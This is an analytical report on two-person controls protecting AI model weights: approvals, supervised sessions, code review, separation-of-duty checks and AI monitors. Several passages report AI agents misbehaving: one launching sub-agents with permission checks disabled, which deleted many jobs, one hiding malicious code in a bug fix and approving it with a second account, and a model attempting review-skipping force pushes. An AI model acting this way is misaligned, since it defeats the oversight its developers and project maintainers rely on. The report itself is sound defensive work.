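RAND nevertheless proposed that its highest security level have no alternative way to recover keys. A good argument for this is that any recovery route that works for the owner might also work for a thief, and the drill shows that an emergency route can need fewer people than the normal one. But *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) warns that if only one key exists, a hardware failure, natural disaster, operator error or malicious act can make it unusable at any time. The paper describes splitting the key into shares as the usual compromise.

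The better choice depends on whether the company has other copies of the weights under separate keys. If it does, losing one key matters little, although each extra copy also needs guarding. If the example developer treated its backup shares as an alternative route and got rid of them, its access list would fall from 50 people to 43, but three people would still have sole access.

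## Approved requests, supervised sessions and reviewed code

The example developer's 40 researchers and engineers don't hold key shares, but each of them can open the weights once a colleague approves a request. "Two-person control" can mean this kind of arrangement, a session that two people attend from start to finish, or a rule that two people must approve any change to the software that handles the weights. The arrangements differ in when the colleague can no longer stop a theft.

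| Control | What the colleague sees | When the colleague can no longer stop a theft | Whether the first person has sole access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved request | Who is asking, and why | After approving | Yes, until the session expires |
| Supervised session | The work as it happens | Once a copy has left the company's systems | No, as long as the colleague is watching and can intervene |
| Reviewed code | The text of the proposed change | Once the change takes effect | Yes, if a harmful change gets through, for as long as it stays in use |

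NIST's catalogue entry for dual authorization, numbered AC-3(2), covers any of these controls, but its stricter glossary definition fits only the supervised session.

### An approval that ends where the work begins

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which came out in May 2025 with the Claude Opus 4 model, describes an approved-request system for model weights. An employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

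1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that helps prove who they are.
2. They give a justification for the request.
3. A second party authorizes the access at the time of the request.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The timing in step 3 stops an employee from using an approval a colleague gave last month for a different task. But Anthropic doesn't say that the approver watches the work or can end it early. On that description, the employee has joint access until the approval arrives and sole access from then until the permission expires, provided the session lets them copy the weights. The approver can judge only the request, and a dishonest engineer with a real experiment to run can justify the request truthfully.

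Anthropic presents the control mainly as a defense against stolen accounts, since a hacker who takes over one engineer's account still needs a colleague to approve the request. However, a hacker who controls the engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to make a legitimate request and then use the approved session. Anthropic also expects the control to reduce the activity its security team has to monitor. Someone on that team might stop a theft in progress if they notice it, but the approver could have prevented it by not responding to the request.

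Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) restates the control in one sentence. The approver is now a second "employee" instead of a second "party", and the control covers "other sensitive resources" as well as the weights. The public version doesn't mention the justification, the timing of the approval or the automatic expiry. They may still be part of the control, because Anthropic removed some of the entry for public safety reasons. Neither document states how long a session lasts or how many people may request or approve one.

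The February report also lists a rule that privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour. Only the account's user has to prove their identity again, so this is not an hourly two-person check. The rule limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials but does little to stop an employee from misusing their own.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, the report lists the same ten security controls as in February, including two-party approval for access to weights. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only the two-party control, but in August it redacted caveats on six controls without identifying them. Outsiders therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not whether two-party approval is still one of those. The controls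 are still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, including anyone who can request access.

Anthropic is also working on a partial substitute for an approver who stays to watch the session. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. This system could check what an employee did after the approval, which the approver never sees. It could stop a theft only if it raised an alarm quickly enough and something then closed the session.

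### When the approval covers a role

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes AccessManager, the company's internal system for giving staff permissions. An employee searches for the resource they need, and GPT-4 suggests a role, or set of permissions, that would give access to it. People check the suggestion in case the model has picked the wrong role. Some roles also require multi-party approval.

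Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary of the same post, lists multi-party approval for "access grants" among the controls that protect unreleased weights. It also describes access through AccessManager as time-bound.

"Time-bound" could mean an hour or three months. A grant that lasts one afternoon works much like Anthropic's sessions, but a 30-day grant lets the employee open the weights at any time during those 30 days without asking anyone again. Even then, both companies could truthfully report that nobody reaches the weights without a second person's approval.

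### How many people have a session open

Suppose each of the example developer's 40 researchers and engineers opens three sessions a week, and each session lasts four hours. That makes 40 × 3 × 4 = 480 hours of open sessions. A week has 168 hours, so on average 480 ÷ 168 = 2.9 of the 40 have sole access at any given moment. (This and the other calculations for the example developer are this report's own arithmetic. They assume that nobody has two sessions open at once and that a session allows copying.)

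Including the three storage administrators, who never need approval, an average of 5.9 people have sole access. The number varies because people don't work evenly around the clock. If all the sessions fall within the same 40 working hours, an average of 12 researchers and engineers have one open during those hours, and none do at night or on weekends.

The average depends heavily on how long a permission lasts:

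| Arrangement for the 40 | Approvals per week | Average number with sole access |
|---|---|---|
| Three four-hour sessions each | 120 | 2.9 |
| The same 12 hours of work each, in one-hour sessions | 480 | 2.9 |
| Three one-hour sessions each, for people who finish within the hour | 120 | 0.7 |
| 30-day grants, renewed without a gap | About 9 | 40 |

Shorter sessions reduce the average only if people were leaving sessions open after they finished. If they need the full 12 hours, they will ask for more sessions, and the company will have to approve four times as many requests with no reduction in sole access. More frequent requests could also make approvers more careless. The 30-day grant needs the fewest approvals, but in practice it turns joint access into standing sole access for everybody.

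All 40 engineers have sole access at some point during a week, so the average of 2.9 understates how many could steal the weights. An engineer planning a theft can choose when to ask for access and needs only one approval, and engineers get three a week for ordinary work.

The average is more useful for judging the risk from outside attackers who get in only briefly. Each engineer has a session open for 12 of the week's 168 hours, so a hacker who takes over one engineer's laptop at a random moment has a 7% chance of finding one open. A hacker who can stay on the laptop for a week will almost certainly get a session. Expiry dates are therefore a better defense if the company also finds intruders quickly.

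An AI agent may also do the work in a session that a person opened. The August report, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of these agents was under automated monitoring, so Anthropic learned about them only because of the deletion. The incident didn't involve stolen weights, but it shows how little an approver may learn from knowing who is asking. An engineer could give an honest reason for a request and then let software do something that neither the engineer nor the approver intended.

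### What an open session allows

An approved user can steal the weights only if the session lets them take out a usable copy. Copying a one-terabyte model in four hours requires a connection that averages about 560 megabits per second. If the company limits outgoing data to a tenth of that rate, the thief needs ten four-hour sessions. Anthropic calls its limits of this kind egress bandwidth controls. In 2025, it described them as preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that stealing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

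RAND goes further in the benchmark for the third of its five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal hackers and insiders. Nobody, including authorized users, should be able to read the weights directly, because that makes copying trivial. RAND suggests several alternatives:

- Users work through functions that the security team has certified as hard to misuse. For example, a user can send text to the model and receive only its answer.
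- Users run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out very little data. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour.
- Users work freely in a closed room on a computer with no outside connections, and security staff make sure that no storage devices enter or leave.

With the 400-kilobyte hourly limit, nobody could take more than 1.6 megabytes out of a four-hour session. A server sending data at the maximum rate all year would release only 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. RAND recommends a wide safety margin because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful. If a tenth of the file were enough, the theft would take nearly 30 years. An engineer in such a session works alone but doesn't have sole access to the weights in any useful sense. However, RAND acknowledged in 2024 that many popular tools for debugging and for studying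 how models work don't meet this standard because they need full access to the weights.

RAND's limits on headcount also depend on what people can do. It would allow 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use the closed room, and 20 to make copies of the weights. The example developer's 40 researchers and engineers are well within the cap of 100 if their sessions have an output limit, but they are twice the cap of 20 if the sessions allow copying. In either case, the three storage administrators would break a separate rule, because RAND says nobody should have persistent access.

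Companies sometimes have a legitimate reason to copy the full weights, such as setting up a new data center. RAND proposes that several people approve the copying each time, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They would approve a fixed number of copies, which would have to stay inside the company's access controls, and the company would monitor and record the copying. Such a request is more concrete than an ordinary request for access because the approvers know how many copies should exist afterwards.

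At the same security level, RAND would have security staff review any sensitive action, including opening the weights, before it happens. It accepts that this may cause a significant delay. Each request would need the agreement of someone whose job is to look for problems, so two friends on the same research team couldn't approve one on their own.

### Two people throughout

RAND's highest security level requires that everyone, including authorized staff, interact with the system only when other trusted and authorized people are present. This supervision resembles the nuclear no-lone zone, and it removes the period of sole access that follows an approved request. If the example developer applied it to the storage administrators as well, the average number of people with sole access would fall from 5.9 to zero.

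That figure assumes that the partner can stop the work. Someone watching a shared screen from home can do little if they can only phone the engineer to object. They need a way to cut the connection, and the session should close automatically if they leave or their internet connection fails, because otherwise the engineer would have sole access. RAND avoids some of this difficulty by keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, where nearly all work happens locally and in person.

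Under RAND's advice, even two dishonest people working together would face further obstacles. Several people would have to approve anything that left the isolated network, and RAND would limit all outgoing data to 50 gigabytes a month. At the level below, guards and digital systems must prevent one or two people from physically reaching the weights without further approval or validation.

Supervising the example developer's 480 hours of sessions would take another 480 hours of staff time. If the 40 people shared the task equally, each would spend 12 hours a week using the weights and 12 hours watching somebody else use them. Two people working on the same experiment could supervise each other and save some of that time, but a partner concentrating on the experiment may notice less.

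In 2024, RAND considered the highest level unachievable at the time. Anthropic has since tested part of it. According to its roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on giving the prototypes matching physical security. The roadmap doesn't mention having two people present, so these tests provide little evidence about how researchers would cope with constant supervision.

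### Two approvals for a change to the code

People can also steal weights without requesting access to them. A program that runs a model has to load the model's weights, so an engineer who can alter that program might make it send a copy elsewhere. Code review is meant to prevent this by having someone else read each change before it takes effect.

RAND proposes that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code, but doesn't specify whether the code's author counts as one of them. If the author counts, a dishonest author has to deceive or recruit one colleague instead of two. A company that reports "two-person code review" should therefore say how many people other than the author must approve.

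In 2025, Anthropic announced extra reviews for "some changes" to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It also named teams responsible for the most critical parts and required engineers to sign their changes cryptographically, which helps show whose key each change came from. Partners that run Claude on their own computers must also have multi-party code review. Maginative's summary lists multi-party approval for infrastructure changes at OpenAI.

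A code reviewer sees more than someone who approves an access request, because the reviewer can read the whole change. But harmful code can look like an ordinary mistake, and once it is running, it can act repeatedly without further approval. An approved session ends after a few hours, while a hidden flaw may last until somebody finds it. Because the change stays on record, a colleague who becomes suspicious a month later can still read and remove it, though that won't bring back weights that have already been taken.

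RAND's fourth security level would require at least 24 hours between someone proposing a change to the code that controls access to the weights and that change taking effect, so that several people, not just the chosen reviewers, have time to see it and block it. The delay is meant to guard against an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. A similar delay would be harder to accept for ordinary access requests, because researchers would have to plan each session a day ahead.

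All of this fails if one person can supply both approvals. ai.rud.is describes a case from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing AI models' hacking abilities with access to the live internet. An AI agent proposed a change to a real open-source project, with malicious code hidden inside a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. This is harder to do in a company's internal system, where strangers can't open accounts, but checking for two accounts still doesn't establish that two people agreed.

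RAND also warns that nobody should be able to skip the review, for instance by using a "force submit" feature or editing the files directly. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely tried something similar, a "force push" to the main branch of a code repository, which overwrites the shared version of the code. If the system allows a force push, the change can take effect without any reviewer seeing it.

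AI is also taking over some of the reviewing. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that people had already approved. That doesn't mean Claude could approve a change to the most sensitive code by itself. If a company let an AI model give the only other approval, the person who wrote the change would have sole access under the definition used here, however good the model was at finding flaws, because they would need no other person's help.

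Reviewed code can lengthen the list of people with joint access. At the example developer, the same 40 researchers and engineers write and review the code that loads the weights, so the list stays at 50. A company with a separate software team would have to add every member whose changes could expose the weights, even if none had ever requested a session.

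## Finding the people who seem to need a partner but can act alone

The example developer's figure of three people with sole access is right only if nobody else on its list can get around the need for a partner. A real company would have to check this. The six kinds of attack Anthropic considered in 2025 included "privilege escalation", in which someone with legitimate but limited access extends it until they can reach sensitive data such as the weights.

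### From routes to people

To find out who can act alone and who needs a partner, the company can start with the weights and work outward:

1. List every route to a usable copy of the weights, including backups, emergency access and programs that load the weights.
2. List the acts that each route needs, and note which of them must come from different people.
3. List everyone who can perform each act.
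4. Add anyone who can give themselves the right to perform an act, or who can perform it in someone else's name. Repeat this step until it adds no new rights.
5. Work out the minimal groups. Anyone who forms a group alone has sole access, whatever their job title says.

Rarely used routes are easy to miss in step 1. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few people "break glass" access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. These people may work in a legal department or in DevOps (the staff who keep software running), and their access can extend to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defenses and some of the departments that hold it know little about technology. A company lawyer could therefore have sole access without having worked on a model.

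Step 4 applies Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara to every employee. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) describe two ways to treat people who can change the access rules. The company can trust them completely within the area they administer, or verify that each change they make is safe. If the company doesn't verify the changes, an accurate count has to treat these people as already having any access they could give themselves.

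### What separation of duty means

Computer scientists call the aim of a two-person rule *separation of duty*. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define it in terms of permissions in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, first presented in 2004. Suppose a task needs several permissions, and a company's policy requires at least k people to complete it. The company meets the policy if no k − 1 people hold all the permissions between them. Under a two-person rule k is 2, so no single person may hold them all.

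One of their examples shows why checking people one at a time isn't enough. Buying goods takes separate permissions to place the order, record the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorize the payment. The policy requires at least three people. Alice belongs to the warehouse and finance departments, so she can confirm the delivery and authorize the payment. Bob belongs to accounting and quality control, so he can record the invoice and place the order. Each has only half of the permissions, but together they can complete a purchase without a third person.

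Li and colleagues also show that a check of current permissions can miss someone who can act alone. Suppose Bob places an order, loses the permission to order and then receives the permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize the payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

The definition needs care at the example developer, where each of the 40 researchers and engineers may both request a session and approve one. Their permissions alone would let any of them act without a partner. Their access is joint only because one software check compares the two names on each request and refuses the request if they match. Li and colleagues call this *dynamic* separation of duty, in which anyone may perform any step but nobody may perform two steps of the same task.

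That check has to cover the request from start to finish. Some systems only stop a person from using two conflicting roles during the same login. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't enforce separation of duty, because the person can use one role, log out and log back in with the other.

### How hard it is to check

Li and colleagues proved that checking a separation-of-duty policy is coNP-complete in general. If someone names k − 1 people who together hold all the permissions, others can easily confirm the violation by adding up what those people hold. But there is no known way to rule out a violation quickly in every case, and a checker may have to eliminate every possible group of k − 1 people.

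The difficulty comes mainly from the size of the groups. When k is 2, a checker has to look at each person only once. The table shows how many groups there are to check among 51 people and among 3,000, by this report's arithmetic. The example developer's true total is 51, as shown later, and 3,000 is the upper end of Habryka's estimate for Anthropic and its partners.

| Question | Groups to check among 51 people | Groups to check among 3,000 people |
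|---|---|---|
| Can anyone act alone? | 51 | 3,000 |
| Can any two people act together? | 1,275 | About 4.5 million |
| Can any three people act together? | 20,825 | About 4.5 billion |

So a company can't use the proof as an excuse for not knowing who has sole access. Checking larger groups is often manageable too. In *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies* (2007), Wang and Li tested a program that checks only minimal groups ("minimal usersets") and ignores people whose permissions make no difference. With 40 users and a task that needed ten permissions, the program took 97.7 seconds on an ordinary workstation of the time to confirm that one arrangement was safe, and 5.7 seconds to reject another. Their policy was more complicated than one that only sets a minimum number of people.

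As a shortcut, many companies forbid anyone from holding two particular roles at once. Checking that staff comply is quick. But Li and colleagues proved that checking whether such bans achieve their purpose is also coNP-complete, even if each ban covers only two roles and the aim is just to stop anyone from acting alone. The answer depends on what each role allows. If one role includes every permission the task needs, no ban on combining roles will help. A company could therefore pass an audit of its role rules while an employee could still do the task alone.

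These results assume that one permission never leads to another. Someone who can edit a list of approvers breaks that assumption, so step 4 has to come before step 5. Step 4 can also be harder. Research on the question of which rights people could eventually obtain dates back to the 1970s, according to *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021). For a general model of access control, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system the model can describe.

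A company can avoid that problem by using a fixed list of people and rights. If it tracks ten kinds of rights for 51 people, step 4 can add at most 510 entries before it stops. The procedure may never finish if people can keep creating new accounts with new rights, so the company should treat any account a person can create as that person's own.

Rights that exclude one another cause further difficulty. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a newer model called next-generation access control. Under realistic assumptions, they found a method much faster than trying every possibility, but it performed close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes. Step 4 avoids this by assuming that people keep every right they gain. This may overstate what some people can do, but that is the better mistake for a security count, because Bob's case shows that taking away a permission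 doesn't always remove the danger.

### The example developer's corrected list

The first three steps give the following result for the example developer (the counts here and below are this report's own arithmetic).

| Route | Acts needed | Who can perform them, according to the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Copying the files | 3 storage administrators |
| Approved session | A request, and approval by a different person | 40 researchers and engineers |
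| Changed code | A proposed change, and approval by a different person | The same 40 |
| Backup | Three different key shares | 7 share holders |

Step 4 changes the result because two of the 40 researchers and engineers maintain the list of approvers. They decide whose approval counts, so each of them can reach the weights without a colleague's agreement.

The company also employs an identity administrator, who manages staff accounts and can act as other users to fix problems. The administrator has never asked for the weights and wasn't on the access list. But the administrator can act as any engineer to supply both the request and the approval, and so can also reach the weights alone.

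Control over identities is valuable to attackers. RAND notes that the SolarWinds hackers forged sign-in tokens for Microsoft's cloud and used them to compromise the cloud resources of the organizations they had attacked.

Repeating step 4 adds nobody else. This depends on some further assumptions about the company: nobody else can edit the approver list or act as another user, there is no "break glass" access, and data center staff can't get readable weights out of the machines. The corrected list is as follows:

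| What a person needs | Original list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else (sole access) | 3 | 6 |
| One partner | 40 | 38 |
| Two partners | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 51 |

The number of people with sole access has doubled, while the total has risen by only one. If the company published only the total, readers would hardly notice the correction. The count becomes 6 + 38*a* + 7*b*, where *a* and *b* have yet to be chosen.

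There are now six minimal groups of one person, 703 pairs of researchers and engineers, and 35 groups of three share holders. A list editor and an ordinary engineer could also take the weights together, but they aren't a minimal group because the editor could take them alone.

Knowing the groups would also help investigators after a theft. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) works out how many people must take part for information to pass from one person to another in the take-grant model of access control, then uses the result to narrow down who could have been involved in a theft. At the example developer, investigators who relied on the original list would have overlooked the identity administrator.

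The company could also reduce the number of people with sole access. Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue that requires dual authorization for changes to selected system components and information. If the company applied this control to the approver list, the two editors would need a partner again. Four people would then have sole access, 40 would need one partner and seven would need two partners. The total would still be 51.

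However, the organization chooses what CM-5(4) covers, so it could truthfully report using the control without applying it to the approver list. RAND's benchmarks leave a similar gap. They classify work on configuration files that affect security as sensitive, and those files would probably include an approver list, but the requirement for two approvals mentions only code.

To bring the number down to three, the company would also have to stop the identity administrator from acting as anyone who has a part in reaching the weights. It would then need to repeat step 4, because someone must be able to change that restriction. If one person can change it alone, then that person, rather than the administrator, can reach the weights without a partner.

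### What an outside checker should ask for

An outsider who hears that six people can reach the weights alone can't tell whether the company looked hard enough for others. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, since revised and retitled, is a guide for people who check security and privacy controls. According to *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of online notes on the guide, assessors examine, interview and test. They can apply these methods to documents, safeguards, the work people do and the people themselves.

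For a two-person rule, reading the policy shows only what the company intended. Interviews may reveal that staff work around the rule, but a manager can sincerely believe that nobody acts alone and be wrong. A checker should therefore ask for at least four things:

- The full history of the approver list, including who made each change. Today's list won't show that someone became an approver for one afternoon.
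- A search of past requests for any in which the requester was also the approver. The search has to match people, because one person may control several accounts, and it should include occasions when an administrator acted as another user.
- The record of exceptions, showing whom the company excused from the rule, who agreed to it and when each exception ended.
- A live test, in which someone requests access to a harmless file protected in the same way as the weights and then tries to approve their own request. The system should refuse.

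The history and the search are only as reliable as the logs they use. NIST advises that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. Another of its controls, AU-9(5), requires two people to approve moving or deleting selected audit records. RAND proposes keeping records of sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. Even with perfect logs, a search that finds no self-approved requests doesn't rule out that someone could approve their own.

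Exceptions can change the number of people with sole access without changing the approver list. In 2025, Anthropic said it was working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and on better metrics for resolving exceptions in time. It didn't say how many exceptions there were or whether any applied to two-party approval for the weights. Most large companies probably have some exceptions, but outsiders can't correct a headcount without knowing about them. If the example developer excused five engineers from needing approval during an urgent repair, the number with sole access would rise from six to 11, while the total stayed at 51.

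The live test matters most because it determines the status of the 38 ordinary researchers and engineers. If the system let people approve their own requests, these 38 would join the six others, and 44 people could reach the weights alone. The checker should repeat the test for every way of making or approving a request, since one refusal doesn't rule out self-approval by another route. RAND warns that nobody should be able to bypass the approval of sensitive code, and that applies equally to requests to open the weights.

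The choice of account also matters. At the example developer, the system would correctly refuse an ordinary engineer, and the checker would learn nothing about the two list editors or the identity administrator. Choosing people at random doesn't help much. If the checker tested five of the 40 researchers and engineers, the chance of including at least one of the editors would be only 24% (this report's arithmetic), and there would be no chance of including the identity administrator.

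It is better to test one account for each distinct set of rights, for the same reason that Wang and Li's program can skip people with identical permissions. The example developer has five such sets, held by the storage administrators, the list editors, the ordinary researchers and engineers, the share holders and the identity administrator. The checker should identify these sets from the system's own data, because two people with the same job title may have different rights.

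All these tests cover only routes that somebody has already thought of. To find others, RAND recommends hiring a highly skilled outside team and giving it employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any other access it needs. Anthropic also uses outside testers, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses its own staff have missed. If such a team gets the weights with one employee's account, the count was wrong. If it fails, the count is more believable but could still be too low.

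A count also goes out of date whenever somebody's rights change. Li and colleagues describe a system that checks every proposed change and allows it only if the policy would still hold. Wang and Li thought even a slow check might be acceptable, because they didn't expect permissions to change often. A check like this could have warned the example developer before it gave two engineers control of the approver list.

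## Whether the second person really checks

The example developer's 38 ordinary researchers and engineers need a colleague's approval to open the weights. A live test can confirm that the system requires a second person's approval, but not that this person checks what they approve. If busy colleagues approve requests without checking them, a dishonest engineer doesn't have to recruit or threaten anyone.

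### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have studied this problem for longer than AI companies, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara's *Double checking the administration of medicines* reviews an early randomized trial in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when checking alone and 2.12 when checking in pairs. The second nurse prevented about one error for every 1,160 medicines. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the trial's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

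Simulations give clearer evidence because the researchers know where the errors are. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) put 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses through a scenario with planted errors. Of the 21 pairs told to double-check, seven caught a planted error that only two of the other 22 pairs noticed. The second check helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

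In a larger simulation at two children's hospitals, 82 nurses checked medicines both alone and in pairs. They caught 66.3% of the planted errors alone and 77.7% when two nurses checked separately. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be chance. But they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, which suggests they were relying on the colleague who would check after them.

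On real wards, nurses rarely check separately. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses that hospital policy required two nurses to check independently. The nurses did so for 36 of them. For 92.5% of the doses, two nurses checked, but one told the other what to expect, such as the name of the drug. Researchers call this a *primed* check. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. When the second check was optional and nurses chose to ask for it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps because a colleague checks more carefully when somebody wants an answer.

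Other evidence is similarly discouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring most double checks and found no difference in errors or harm. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, the median participant carried out one of the seven steps in a double check.

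These nurses were trying to catch honest mistakes, whereas a dishonest engineer wants the check to fail and can prime the approver by choosing what to tell them. If the approver at an AI company reads only the requester's justification, the company is using the same weak form of checking as the Sydney nurses. An independent check would start from something the requester didn't write, such as the team's record of planned experiments.

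### What code reviewers notice

Even code reviewers, who can read a whole change, miss many flaws. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review a code change with two security flaws. The flaws were an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Without special instructions, 3% of reviewers found one flaw and 21% found the other. Among reviewers told to look for security problems, the figures were about 46% and 62%. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to those two flaws.

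Many of the reviewers evidently had the skill to find the flaws but were looking for something else. Similarly, an approver who asks whether an experiment makes scientific sense may never ask whether it is a cover for theft. Telling approvers to look for theft takes almost no effort, but each participant did only one review, so the study doesn't show whether the instruction would still work after hundreds of honest requests. The flaws were also of common types, and a thief would probably hide theirs better.

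AI has since given reviewers much more to read. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It said customers described the same problem, with many changes skimmed rather than read closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found more code but fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects.

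Comments per line are a rough measure, and other research is less one-sided. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written changes get no review and that automated agents do much of the reviewing that does occur. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. People may therefore give AI-written changes more attention than other changes when they review them, but AI-written changes often get no human review.

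Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. That seems right for code, where the danger is in the details, but it is too strong for access requests, because an approver who knows nothing about an experiment can still notice that the requester is on vacation.

### Why attention fades

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually shows its user a command before running it, unless the user has already allowed commands of that type. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report judged this review to be weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the user's request. It said the likely reason was that users aren't very cautious, because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the agent to make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

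This evidence concerns commands written by an AI model, not requests for model weights. An agent can ask for approval many times in an hour, while an approver at the example developer handles about three requests a week, each from a colleague they may know. Approvers of weight access should therefore be less tired of approving requests, but they may have even less reason to expect trouble.

The example developer's 120 requests a week come to 6,240 a year. Suppose one request in ten years is dishonest. This rate is invented, and the calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own arithmetic. Someone who approved every request without reading it would then make the right decision 99.998% of the time. If the 40 researchers and engineers shared the work equally, each would approve 1,560 requests over the decade, and 39 of them would never see the dishonest one. Refusing a request,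 however, immediately keeps a colleague from starting work.

It is harder to refuse someone more senior. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. It also lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available second nurse and a belief that the check isn't necessary. An AI company with a deadline is likely to face all of these obstacles.

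Approvers may also rely on one another, a problem that Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, described in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Engineers who add a backup assume that the original part will work as well as it did before. That holds for a pump, but people who know that somebody else is checking may check less carefully. Sagan called this "social shirking". He also described overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the additional protection.

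A second approver can therefore make things worse. Suppose one careful approver misses 30% of dishonest requests. If a second person is just as careful and the two judge independently, both will miss 9%. But if each relies on the other and misses 60%, both will miss 36%, which is more than one careful approver would miss alone. In this example, adding the second person lets more dishonest requests through once each person's miss rate rises above about 55%.

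A company can counter this by making one named person answerable for each decision, which gives that person a reason to read the request before approving it. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them.

### Several signatures, one false display

Even careful approvers can fail together if they all depend on the same source of information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people's signatures, and its chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of those who signed. The signers, none of whom was part of the plot, saw what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they approved gave the thieves control of the wallet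 that held the money.

All the signers had relied on the same false display, and another signer looking at it would probably have approved the transaction too. Requiring several signatures still made it harder for one dishonest employee to steal the money, but it gave little protection against an error that reached every signer at once. Sagan called such failures "common-mode" errors. Because of them, one can't simply multiply the approvers' individual miss rates to get the chance that all of them miss a problem.

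At the example developer, the requester and the approver see the request on the same internal page. If the page showed the wrong name or the wrong files, even an attentive approver could approve a request different from the one they saw. The approver needs a second source of information that someone controlling the page can't change. For example, the approver could phone the requester or look up the list of files in the storage system. The company could also have the approver use a separate device, as long as it shows the details in readable form.

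### Whether an AI system can be the second party

An AI approver doesn't get bored, and it can catch far more dangerous actions than people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces the user's approval of each action. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task. Hightower (2026), a software writer, reports that in Anthropic's study people approved 97% of permission prompts and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%.

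Anthropic also uses an AI supervisor to look for misbehavior in its staff's Claude Code sessions. Anthropic reported in February that it caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks in artificial test sessions, and between 98% and 100% in two smaller sets written by outsiders. In real use, it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, an AI tool summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic hadn't tested the filter, so the 91% applies only to the first step.

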